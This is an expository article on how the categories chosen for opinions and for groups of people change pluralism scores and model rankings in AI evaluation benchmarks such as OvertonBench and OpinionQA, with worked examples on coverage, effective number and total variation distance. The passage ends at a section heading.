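# How the choice of viewpoint categories affects pluralism scores for AI systems

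## What pluralism scores measure and where the categories enter

In artificial intelligence research, pluralism means that a system represents the range of views people hold on contested questions. Research on pluralism mostly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers test these models by comparing their answers to such questions with human opinion, and publish the results as scores and rankings. Someone must first draw up a viewpoint taxonomy, a list of categories into which the test sorts opinions, answers or people. The categories may be political parties, positions on a policy, countries, moral principles or clusters of survey participants.

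Much of the worry behind the tests comes from how developers train the models. A model first learns from a very large body of text. Developers then adjust it, often with human ratings of its answers, in a stage called post-training or alignment. In *Position*, the paper that gave the field its vocabulary, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object that this second stage fits the model to an average preference and treats human variation as noise. They compared models before and after post-training on multiple-choice survey questions, using a distance that is zero when the model's spread of answers matches the public's. For the model Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and nearly all the other models they tried also moved away from the human distribution.

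Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, focus more on public debate. As people get more of their information from a handful of models, views that the models leave out become harder to come across, and the models can shape the political agenda through the topics they favour, much as newspapers once did. The researchers accept that some narrowing is welcome, since post-training also removes abusive and inaccurate text. Measuring how varied the answers are is therefore of little use unless the test specifies, through its categories, which variety matters.

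### Three aims

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the field's aims with an invented example about whether a city should expand car-free streets. In the example, 50 per cent of people want to expand them broadly, 30 per cent want to expand them with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access for cars.

Overton pluralism is the aim of presenting the whole range of reasonable views on a question in an answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. On car-free streets, a model meets the aim by setting out all three positions, however many people hold each.

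Under steerable pluralism, a model faithfully adopts a perspective when a user asks it to. For example, if the user asks it to put access for people with limited mobility first, the model should explain that priority and apply it throughout its answer. Changing the answer is not enough if the new one caricatures the perspective.

Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. A model has it if its answers occur as often as they do in a stated human population, which Wu and Bodhwani write as

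P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g),

where x is the question, y an answer and g the population, with M for the model and H for humans. Asked about car-free streets a thousand times, the model would favour broad expansion about 500 times, exemptions about 300 times and current access about 200 times.

A model that gives the same balanced, three-sided answer every time satisfies the Overton aim but fails the distributional one. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) re-examined the reported loss of diversity after post-training. They traced most of it to models dropping irrelevant material and combining into one long response what they had earlier spread over several. The same change can therefore be a loss by the distributional standard and a gain by the Overton standard, even when the list of viewpoints stays the same.

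Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that each definition also leaves a choice to the researcher, who must decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives a user may request or which population the model should match. They ask whose distribution a general-purpose chatbot should match, but leave the question open. They think researchers must accept this difficulty to measure pluralism precisely, and ask them to justify each decision.

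### How researchers make a score

The work starts with the questions, which the research team usually writes or takes from an existing survey. Asking "Should the city expand car-free streets?" narrows the debate, whereas "What should the city do about traffic?" would bring in a different set of viewpoints, including ones about bus lanes, parking charges and new roads. The form of the question matters too. Peter and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models gave very different results when the wording changed, or when they could answer in free text instead of having to choose between options.

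The team next chooses a list of viewpoints or groups. The three positions on car-free streets are only one of many ways to sort that debate. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, reviewed 227 papers and found 15 concepts that researchers use to capture perspectives in text, including values, ideologies, stances, emotions, claims and arguments. A stance list typically has three entries (for, against, neutral), and people who want exemptions don't fit well into any of them. On a list of values, "expand, so that children can play safely" and "keep access, so that ambulances can get through" might both fall under security, although they are opposite answers to the council's question. A list of arguments would separate these two answers, as well as two residents who want the same policy for different reasons.

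The list of categories may come from the research team, from an older questionnaire, or from participants who propose and vote on statements. Software can also form the groups, though people often revise them. In their study of climate solutions, Peter and colleagues had software cluster 12,000 key terms from the models' answers, then merged and split the clusters by hand until each seemed coherent. They ended up with 48 topics, but another team might have settled on 30 or 80.

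Wider participation changes who chooses the categories, but someone still has to choose them. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, describes a project on images of public spaces in which participants produced 634 concepts and workshops then reduced them to six criteria, such as safety, comfort and accessibility. Mushkani accepts that computation needs this kind of compression, but objects to categories that the people affected cannot challenge or revise later, even where the project has consulted them and the outputs look diverse.

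The test also needs a human reference, the people whose opinions serve as the standard. For car-free streets, this could be everyone in the city, residents of the affected streets, or commuters who drive in, and each group would give different shares for the three positions. Researchers choose the reference, though the survey data they can get often limits their options. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between references based on an undivided population, a country or region, and a subgroup such as an age band.

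Categories of opinions, such as "expand with exemptions", are easy to confuse with categories of people, such as "car owners". An Overton test can work with a list of opinions alone, while a distributional test that compares groups needs both the answer options and the groups whose answers it tallies. OpinionQA compares models with demographic groups in the United States in this way, and GlobalOpinionQA compares them with countries.

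How people are grouped can by itself determine a result, as Wu and Bodhwani show with a simple calculation that also applies to the city. Suppose that half the residents own cars, and that 80 per cent of those without a car want more car-free streets, compared with 20 per cent of owners. A model that reverses these two figures is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points, but its pooled answers still split 50–50, as the city's do. The model's error is therefore zero when all residents form one category and 60 points when they are divided by car ownership.

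Once the lists exist, each answer has to be assigned to a category. A model might write that the city should extend its pedestrian zones "while respecting the needs of local businesses". Whether that counts as broad expansion or expansion with exemptions depends on the judge, who may be a human rater or another language model. Peter and colleagues used a rule that assigned a term to a topic if at least 30 per cent of its 20 nearest neighbours, by similarity of meaning, belonged to that topic. When they checked a sample by hand, the rule's assignments matched their own in 88 per cent of cases, and most of the disagreements concerned terms for which either label was defensible. Such cases are hard to call errors because the boundary between the two topics is unclear.

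Researchers must also decide how well an answer has to represent a view for that view to count. An answer might argue for expansion over four paragraphs and add only that "some shopkeepers object", which may not be enough to represent the people who want to keep current access. Researchers settle such cases with a threshold. OvertonBench, the test in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), requires an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 from the people who hold the view.

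Even a method without predefined categories needs a threshold. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) place human and model texts as points in a space where similar texts lie close together. They count a human text as covered if a model's text falls within a chosen radius of it, and compare the model's coverage with that of a fresh human sample of the same size. In a task where people list uses for a common object, the models reached 21 per cent of the human level at the smallest of three radii and 60 per cent at the largest. The models stayed below the human sample at every radius, so that finding depends less on the choice of radius than the percentages do.

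Last come the weights and the average. The simplest score for the Overton aim is coverage, the share of listed viewpoints that an answer represents, each counted equally:

coverage = number of listed viewpoints represented ÷ number of viewpoints listed.

If an answer presents both expansion positions but omits the current access position, it scores 2/3, or 0.67, when all viewpoints have equal weight. Weighted coverage counts each viewpoint in proportion to the people who hold it, so the same answer scores 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80. The researcher then averages the scores over all the questions. Wu and Bodhwani warn that equal weights are sensitive to how a team defines its components, because splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion has changed. They do not conclude that population weights are always better. Estimating public opinion requires population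 weights, but when a tool is meant to support deliberation, there may be good reason to give a neglected argument as much room as a popular one.

Few projects defend these decisions in detail. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who reviewed a range of them, said in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) that some choices seemed a little random and came with little justification. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates the choices, such as what to count as a value and how to measure it, from the question of who has the legitimate authority to make them. On this account, no single implementation of pluralism is correct, which makes it more important to know how much each choice changes the result.

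### Which categories the field relies on

Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 studies on pluralism or closely related subjects that were made public up to 14 October 2026. Of these, 29 stated both an aim and a human reference clearly enough to include in a matrix. The matrix has 38 entries because some papers evaluate more than one combination of aim and reference.

| Aim | Undivided population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
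|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |

All four Overton entries treat the population as a whole. All the steerable entries and 15 of the 18 distributional entries divide people only by country or subgroup. An Overton score therefore depends mainly on how the researchers divided opinions. Steerable and distributional scores also depend on how they divided people, which is usually by whatever the survey recorded, such as nationality, age or education.

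The counts are a rough guide. One person did the coding, and Wu and Bodhwani present the empty cells as limits of their search, so work that fits those cells may still exist. They add that the empty steerable cell depends partly on their coding conventions. One of the four Overton entries is also open to dispute because Yang and colleagues describe their framework as distributional. Wu and Bodhwani filed it under Overton because it measures coverage and does not match frequencies. A test coded as "undivided" may still sort people. OvertonBench clusters its participants by their opinions, but the matrix's subgroup column covers only social and demographic attributes, so it excludes those clusters.

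### Level and order

The question is when using a different list of categories, for the same model answers, changes the level of the scores, the order of the models, or both.

Suppose model A answers the council's question with two positions, expansion in the city centre and expansion with exemptions. Model B presents only the case for keeping current access, but gives three reasons: trade for shops, access for disabled people and routes for ambulances. On the original list of three positions, A's coverage is 0.67 and B's is 0.33. Splitting "expand broadly" into "expand across the whole city" and "expand in the centre" lowers A's score to 0.50 (two of four positions) and B's to 0.25 (one of four), so A stays ahead. Splitting only "keep current access" into its three reasons gives A 0.40 (two of five positions) and B 0.60 (three of five), so B now scores higher although neither answer has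 changed.

Whether a change in ranking or in score level matters depends on how the score is used. A company choosing between models needs the ranking to stay the same. The level matters to anyone claiming, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues do, that current models cover only a fraction of the Overton window, because that fraction has no fixed meaning if a finer list of categories would halve it.

Published rankings change from one study to the next, but the studies rarely isolate the cause. OpenAI's o4-mini ranked first in a pilot of OvertonBench with 100 people and 30 questions, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported separately. DeepSeek V3 ranked first in the full study, which had 1,208 people and 60 questions. The participants, questions and viewpoints all changed between the two, so the difference in ranking cannot be attributed to the categories alone. To measure the categories' effect,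 a researcher has to score the same answers again with a different list of viewpoints.

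## Mathematics: what splitting or merging categories does to a score

Simple invented answers are enough to show how changing the categories affects a score. A researcher can merge several categories into one, or refine a category by splitting it into several. As long as every opinion still belongs to exactly one category, the list remains a partition, and the formula determines how much the score changes.

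A list of views on cars in a city centre might contain four positions: a full ban, a weekend ban, a ban with exemptions for residents, and keeping current access. The first three all restrict cars, so a coarser list would have only two categories, "restrict" and "keep".

### Four formulas

In symbols, the two coverage scores are:

coverage = (1/n) Σ cᵢ

weighted coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ

Here n is the number of viewpoints, cᵢ is 1 if the answer covers viewpoint i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the share of people who hold that viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference between coverage and weighted coverage with a question on gun control, for which their survey produced six viewpoints. An answer that covers only support for stricter laws, held by about 61 per cent of participants, and a mixed position, held by about 5 per cent, has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33, and a weighted coverage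 of 0.66. Merging the four omitted viewpoints into one would double coverage to 2/3. Weighted coverage would stay at 0.66, because the answer would still omit the views of the same third of participants.

The other two formulas apply to a model's answers over many runs. The effective number is the number of equally common categories that would be just as diverse as the observed ones:

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

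where pᵢ is the share of answers in category i. For answers split 50–30–20 between three positions, D = 1/(0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 2.6, slightly less than three because the split is uneven. The mathematician Tom Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, gives the number a concrete meaning: if someone keeps drawing pairs of answers at random, D is the average number of pairs it takes to find two answers in the same category. Ecologists use the formula for species, and political scientists use it to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

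Total variation distance compares the model with a human reference. If P(y) is the share of people who choose answer y and Q(y) is the model's share, then

TV = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

The sum is halved because it counts each misplaced answer twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, people split 70–20–10 over three answers and the model splits 70–30–0. The distance is only 0.1, although the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Merging the last two answers reduces the distance to zero and hides the omission.

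### A ranking that reverses

Suppose model A gives each of the four positions on cars equally often, while model B divides its answers equally between the full ban and current access.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 25% | 50% |
| Weekend ban | 25% | 0% |
| Ban with exemptions | 25% | 0% |
| Keep current access | 25% | 50% |
| Effective number, four categories | 4 | 2 |
| Effective number, two categories | 1.6 | 2 |

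With four categories, A's squared shares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, which gives an effective number of 4. B's add up to 2 × 1/4 = 1/2, which gives 2. After the three bans merge, A has 3/4 of its answers under "restrict" and 1/4 under "keep". Its squared shares add up to 9/16 + 1/16 = 10/16, which gives 1.6. B still has half its answers in each category and stays at 2. The merge leaves both models' answers unchanged, but A goes from twice as diverse as B to less diverse.

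Both rankings reflect real differences between A and B. A planner who wants ideas for restricting cars would find more of them in A's answers. A resident who worries that the model favours one side would prefer B, since three quarters of A's answers support a restriction.

The reversal follows from what Leinster calls the chain rule. The effective number on a fine list equals the effective number on the coarse list multiplied by an average of the diversity within each coarse category. For A, "restrict" contains three equally common positions and "keep" contains one. The rule's weights favour the larger category and give an average of 2.5, so A's effective number on the fine list is 1.6 × 2.5 = 4. B has only one position in each category, so its effective number is 2 × 1 = 2. Merging removes the second factor, which is never below 1, so merging can never raise an effective number and splitting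 can never lower it. The order reverses here because merging divides A's effective number by 2.5, and that number was only twice B's.

A different diversity formula would not have prevented this. The effective number above, which squares the shares, is the q = 2 case of a family of formulas in which a higher q gives rare categories less weight. At q = 0 the formula counts the categories present, so A and B tie at 2 after the merger. At q = 1 A falls to 1.75, and at infinite q, where only the most common category matters, it falls to 1.33. B stays at 2 throughout, so the order reverses for every q above zero. Leinster recommends plotting the results for the whole family, partly to stop researchers from picking the measure that best supports their conclusion. But the whole plot is based on one list of categories, and researchers could still pick a list that suits their conclusion.

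Merging categories can also reverse which answer scores higher on coverage. Suppose one answer presents all three bans and omits current access, while another presents only the full ban and current access. On the list of four, the first scores 3/4 and the second 2/4. If the three bans are merged into one category that counts as covered when an answer presents any of them, the first scores 1/2 and the second 2/2.

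Weighting categories by population does not rule this out. Suppose 10 per cent of residents want a full ban, 25 per cent a weekend ban, 25 per cent a ban with exemptions, and 40 per cent current access. The first answer has a weighted coverage of 0.60 and the second 0.50. After the merger, the first stays at 0.60 and the second rises to 1.00, because it now gets credit for the half of residents who want a weekend ban or a ban with exemptions, even though it mentions neither.

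Often there is no obvious list of categories. A city could close its centre to cars for any number of hours a week, and a researcher could divide that scale into two categories or twenty. *Diversity in Biology* (Xu, Böttcher and Chou, 2019) describes the same problem with continuously varying biological traits, where widening the bins changes the counts of types and therefore the diversity score.

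Researchers often divide a score by its maximum to make lists of different lengths comparable. Merging categories can raise a score normalised in this way, even though it cannot raise an effective number. For example, one evenness index that Xu and colleagues describe divides the logarithm of the q = 1 effective number by the logarithm of the number of types. If the number of types is the length of the list, merging four categories into two raises B's score from 0.5 to 1 and lowers A's from 1 to 0.81.

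### Equal weights and duplicate viewpoints

With equal weights, each of n viewpoints has a weight of 1/n. Splitting one viewpoint in two gives its halves a combined weight of 2/(n + 1), which is more than 1/n whenever n is at least 2. In the two-category list, splitting "restrict" raises its weight from 1/2 to 2/3 and lowers the weight of "keep" from 1/2 to 1/3.

Repeated splitting has no natural limit. On the coarse list of "keep" and "restrict", an answer that covers only "restrict" scores 1/2. If "restrict" is split into ten variants and the answer covers all of them, it scores 10/11, or 0.91. If "keep" is split into ten variants instead, the same answer scores 1/11, or 0.09. The extreme case is a clone, a category that duplicates or nearly duplicates another. Duplication has a similar effect within the models that Wu and Bodhwani discuss, which mix the outputs of several components, each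 standing for a perspective. In an equal mixture of two components, adding a copy of one raises that perspective's share of the output from a half to two thirds.

The length of the list also sets a floor for published scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues calculated that a model covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 0.169 on OvertonBench. To get this figure, one is divided by the number of viewpoints for each question, and the results are averaged. The figure therefore depends only on how many clusters of participants each question produced. With half as many clusters for every question, the same performance would score 0.338. This makes a coverage score hard to interpret unless researchers also report how long the lists are.

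Weighted coverage avoids the problem as long as the answer covers either all the parts of a split viewpoint or none of them. The parts divide the original holders between them, so their weights add up to the old weight. However, a view held by 2 per cent of people can never add more than 0.02 to the score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues regard equal weights as more faithful to the Overton aim. They offer the weighted version for cases with a long tail of rare viewpoints, where leaving out a rare one should lower the score less than leaving out a common one.

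The two requirements conflict because, if the weights depend only on the number of viewpoints listed, splitting one viewpoint must change the balance between it and the rest. To resist this effect, a rule needs more information, such as how prevalent each viewpoint is or how similar the viewpoints are. Similarity-sensitive diversity measures and clone-robust weights use similarity.

Splitting a group can also change an average taken over groups of people. Suppose half the residents own cars, and a model's distance from the human answers is 0.6 for owners and 0.2 for everyone else. The plain average over the two groups is 0.40. Splitting the owners into petrol and electric, each with a distance of 0.6, raises it to (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.2)/3 = 0.47. An average weighted by population stays at 0.40, and the figure for the worst-served group stays at 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani consider none of these averages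 correct for every purpose and ask researchers to choose the one that fits their claim.

In ecology, Reeve, Leinster and colleagues (2014) call this kind of split "shattering" in *How to partition diversity*. They imagine a landscape with four real communities of species, where a surveyor draws an extra boundary through one community although the species are the same on both sides. They argue that this should not change the effective number of distinct communities. Their own measure of that number meets this requirement, but most of the earlier measures they considered do not. They also keep some measures that shattering does change. One of these shows how much of the whole would survive the loss of a community, and it should rise when a community has an identical neighbour. Sensitivity to duplicates is therefore a fault only in measures of how many different things there are.

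### Merging answer options

Merging answer options can never increase total variation distance, because |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, where a and b are the model's errors on the two merged options. If both errors are in the same direction, the distance stays the same. If the model gives one option too often and the other too rarely, the errors partly or wholly cancel and the distance shrinks.

Merging categories can change which of two models ranks higher, because it can reduce their distances from the residents by different amounts. Suppose residents split 50–30–20 between expanding car-free streets broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. One model splits its answers 70–10–20 and another 50–20–30. Their distances from the residents are 0.20 and 0.10, so the second is closer. After the two expansion options merge, the residents split 80–20, the first model 80–20 and the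 second 70–30. The first model's distance falls to zero, while the second's stays at 0.10. The first model's errors disappear because they were only in how it divided support between the two expansion options, whereas the second model gives too little support to expansion as a whole.

The rule holds for every "f-divergence", a large family of distances between distributions that includes total variation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) put it, "discarding part of an observation cannot increase the divergence." Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. *Total Variation Meets Differential Privacy* (2023) gives a version that allows for randomness in the sorting, so it also covers a judge who sometimes puts an answer in the wrong category. If the judge makes the same kinds of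 mistakes at the same rates with human and model answers, those mistakes can make the model look closer to people but never further from them.

A researcher can always merge the list into two categories without changing the total variation distance, by putting the options that the model gives too often in one category and all the others in the second. For the model that splits 70–10–20, the two categories are "expand broadly" and everything else, and the distance is still 0.20. Dividing the options into expansion and current access also produces two categories, but the distance is then zero. The number of categories alone therefore does not determine how much error a test can detect.

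### Merging groups of people

The rule for groups is similar. A population's answers are a mixture of its groups' answers, weighted by group size. When people's answers and the model's answers are pooled with the same weights, the distance for the whole population cannot exceed the weighted average of the groups' distances. This follows from joint convexity, which the lecture notes also give for every f-divergence.

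The pooled distance can be much smaller than the distance for each group. In Wu and Bodhwani's calculation, a model swaps the answers of two equally large groups, so each group has a distance of 0.6 but the pooled distance is zero. The errors cancel completely here only because the groups are the same size. If the groups made up 70 and 30 per cent of the population, the pooled distance would be 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24, still well below the 0.6 for each group.

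Finer groups are not always better. Wu and Bodhwani point out that each further division leaves fewer respondents per group, and small samples create distances by chance. Suppose a group is truly split 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and the model matches it perfectly. Chance alone produces an average measured distance of 0.04 with 100 respondents, 0.12 with ten, and 0.25 with two. Part of the extra error measured with finer groups may therefore be noise.

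Geographers have long dealt with a version of this problem in measuring segregation. Their measures compare the make-up of districts with that of the whole country, so the results depend on where the boundaries run. *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly shape connections* (Happenhofer, Loomba and colleagues, 2026) shows that one standard measure, the dissimilarity index, is a total variation distance divided by its maximum. It also gives an example of two different layouts with the same score. If every district contains only one of two groups, the index is the same whether the districts alternate like a checkerboard or each group has its own half of the country. Merging neighbouring districts in pairs would give the two cases different scores. On the checkerboard, each pair would contain both groups and the index would fall to zero,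 while in the divided country most pairs would still contain only one group.

### When a ranking is safe

Merging categories cannot reverse the order of two models' coverage scores if the first model covers everything the second covers on the fine list, and a merged category counts as covered when an answer covers any part of it. Whenever the second model covers a merged category, it covers some part of it, and the first model covers that part too. The first model therefore never scores lower, whether the weights are equal or proportional to population. It can still lose its lead. For example, an answer with all three bans beats one with only the full ban by 3/4 to 1/4 on the fine list, but the two tie at 1/2 after the merger.

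The guarantee does not hold when categories are split. On the coarse list, an answer with the full ban and current access covers everything that an answer with three bans covers, but on the fine list it scores 2/4 and the other answer scores 3/4. A researcher who wants to use the guarantee must therefore check coverage on the finest list under consideration. When scores are averaged over many questions, the first model must cover everything the second covers on each question, because a higher average is not enough for the guarantee to hold.

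The score also depends on how a test decides that an answer covers a viewpoint. Unlike the "any part" rule, OvertonBench's formal definition requires a majority of a viewpoint's holders to feel represented, though in practice Poole-Dayan and colleagues apply their threshold of 4 to the holders' average rating. Merging two groups averages their ratings together, so low ratings in one can offset high ratings in the other. The following invented ratings, for four groups of equal size, illustrate this.

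| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Weekend ban | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Ban with exemptions | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Keep current access | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Coverage, four groups | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| Average over the three bans | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Coverage, two groups | 0/2 | 1/2 |

Model C covers two viewpoints, including the only one that D covers, but D scores higher after the merger. C barely reached the threshold for two groups and fell far short for the third, while D was close to the threshold for all three.

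Scores based on approval may not meet the guarantee's starting condition, that a wider answer scores at least as well as a narrower one. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) contrasts such a score with OvertonBench's coverage score, which rises as an answer includes more perspectives. Adding one group's perspective may lower another group's approval, and a longer answer is harder to read. An answer that contains everything in another answer, and more, could therefore score lower even if no categories are merged.

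Under total variation, the ranking of two models is certain to hold after categories are merged in fewer cases. A model that matches people exactly on the fine list will also match them on every coarser one. If one model's errors are half the size of another's on every option, and in the same direction, it will never be the more distant of the two. Real models are unlikely to fit either case.

The formulas cannot show how often reversals occur in real tests. The four positions on cars allow 15 different partitions. By effective number, model A leads in ten, model B leads in two, and they tie in three. Researchers do not choose partitions at random, so the chance of a reversal is not simply two in fifteen. One of the two partitions that put B ahead, "restrict" and "keep", is probably the first that most people would think of. The frequency also depends on how real models answer. Reversals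 will be rare if models that mention many variants of one side usually mention the other side as well.

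## Opinion surveys: answer options, demographic groups and countries

Opinion surveys supply categories for both opinions and people, because the pollster writes the answer options and records each respondent's party, religion, age or country. A researcher who asks a language model the same questions can compare its answers with those of any recorded group, but has to work with the pollster's categories.

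### OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, ran between 2017 and 2021. For each question, the paper treats the probabilities that a model gives to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on) as the model's spread of opinion. It then compares this spread with those of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups, defined by 12 attributes such as age, income and religion.

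Total variation distance would count every wrong option as equally wrong. Suppose everyone in the survey answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends in "not at all". One model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". The first is clearly closer, but both have a total variation distance of 1. Santurkar and colleagues therefore number the options in order and use the Wasserstein distance, W, which is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move to match people's. With N options, the score for a question is

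alignment = 1 − W/(N − 1).

The first model scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and the second scores 0.

This makes the score depend on how finely the pollster divided the scale. If every respondent answers "a fair amount" and a model always answers "not much", the next option down, the model scores 0.67. Merging the four options into two, "a lot" and "little", puts the same answers at opposite ends of the scale and lowers the score to 0. Merging options can never increase total variation distance, but here it triples the normalised Wasserstein distance.

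The options also need an order. Santurkar and colleagues leave out "Refused" and give a final hedging option, such as "neither", the average of the other options' numbers. However, *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) estimates that only about 40 per cent of OpinionQA's answer sets have a clear order.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. All 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closest to liberal, educated and wealthy respondents, whereas the models without that training were closest to moderates and people on lower incomes. One feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99 per cent of its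 probability on a single option.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each of two distributions with their average and ignores the order of the options.

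The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of respondents in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35 per cent, while 41 per cent of Americans, 49 per cent of Turks and 83 per cent of Russians chose the economy. Asking the model how someone from a given country would answer moved its answers towards that country's, sometimes too far. When answering as a Russian, it gave a probability of 74 per cent to the view that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable", which about 31 per cent of Russian respondents held.

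### Changing the answer options

When researchers change the answer options, they usually ask the model the question again, so its answers can change along with the categories. Its answers can also change when only the layout does. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the four options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between the human answers of 15 countries. A small difference between two countries' scores could therefore come from the layout alone.

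In their second experiment, Khan and colleagues tested the effect of adding a neutral option. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier forced models to choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that GPT-4o valued lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues compared every pair of the 11 countries on two scales. A four-point scale with no neutral option produced a ranking of countries, as in the earlier work. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries scored exactly 0.50. The claim that the model ranks lives by nationality therefore depends on leaving out the neutral option, although a forced choice may still reveal a slight leaning that a neutral option hides.

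Changing the format can also reverse a ranking of models. Merzlyakova and colleagues tested three small models on 158 questions about gender from OpinionQA. In one version, the model chose between the original options. In another, it rated its agreement with each option separately, and the researchers rescaled the average ratings to add up to 1. Mistral 7B was closest to the public when it chose between options and furthest when it gave ratings, while Gemma 12B showed the reverse. This reversal can't be attributed to the categories alone, because a model can agree with two incompatible statements when it rates them separately. Merzlyakova and colleagues also attribute part of the improvement under ratings to the averaging.

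A cleaner test merges the options in answers that people have already given. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) does this with a questionnaire on digital skills. Language models chose the lowest of four options in only 16 of 9,100 answers about computers, so a developer relying on them would have merged the two lowest options. The same merger in the human data left the questions in the same order of difficulty, but it put 26 per cent of respondents at the bottom of the scale. An index of how well the questionnaire distinguishes between people also fell from 3.31 to 2.26. The study concerns skills rather than opinions, but it shows that merging options can preserve a ranking while discarding much of the information about people.

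Some researchers merge answer options because models use the original scale poorly. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that models gave noisy, flat or extreme answers on ten-point World Values Survey scales, so it reduces the scales to "positive" and "negative". It rejects three or four bins because their cut-points would be arbitrary, but two bins also need a cut-point. Two bins also cannot distinguish mild from strong approval.

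Keeping only each group's most common answer can also discard information. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses OpinionQA questions on which two groups' majority answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Two groups that split 51–49 and 49–51 on a yes-or-no question would meet this condition. The paper warns that this method can exaggerate differences between groups, and that using the full distributions may change the order of the groups. Santurkar and colleagues similarly found that text-davinci-003 looks highly representative of Democrats if one compares only their most common answers, but misses the disagreement among them.

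### Dividing respondents into groups

OpinionQA's published scores show how a model's alignment changes when the same answers are compared with those of different groups of people. The table gives the scores of three OpenAI models for five of the groups.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.697 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
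| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.716 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.710 | 0.708 |

Of the nine models, ada has the highest score for every ideology and income group, so its lead does not depend on which of these groups is the reference. The two text-davinci models have closer scores, and their ranking reverses for very liberal respondents. The choice of attribute also affects how unequally a model appears to represent groups. For text-davinci-003, the gap between the best- and worst-represented groups is 0.060 by ideology but 0.016 by income.

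The order of the groups also depends on the topic. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and checked whether the group a model matched best overall was also its best match on each topic. Averaged over the attributes, this held for 39 to 62 per cent of topics, depending on the model. For example, text-davinci-003 leans liberal overall but was closest to conservatives on religion.

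People in the same demographic group often disagree. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) examines a survey in which people chose two of nine environmental measures. Two respondents of the same sex, age band, education and region chose the same pair of measures 3.7 per cent of the time. If all 36 possible pairs were equally popular, the figure would be 2.8 per cent. Among respondents simulated by the model GPT-6-sol, it was 46.3 per cent. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, by Ali, Zhao and colleagues, reports similar disagreement among people who rated how toxic a model's answers were. On an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement within groups such as liberals, women or Black participants was between 0.33 and 0.44.

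A test can therefore show that a model matches a group's average answer without showing that it represents the group's members. Results vary on how well models capture even the average differences between groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction of 382 group differences right about 79 to 83 per cent of the time. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, none of six models got more than 51 of 110 right. Differences between the tasks may explain much of the gap. The first study counted only differences larger than sampling noise and gave half credit when a model gave a group the national figure. The second had models answer as 640 individual personas.

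### Country as a stand-in for culture

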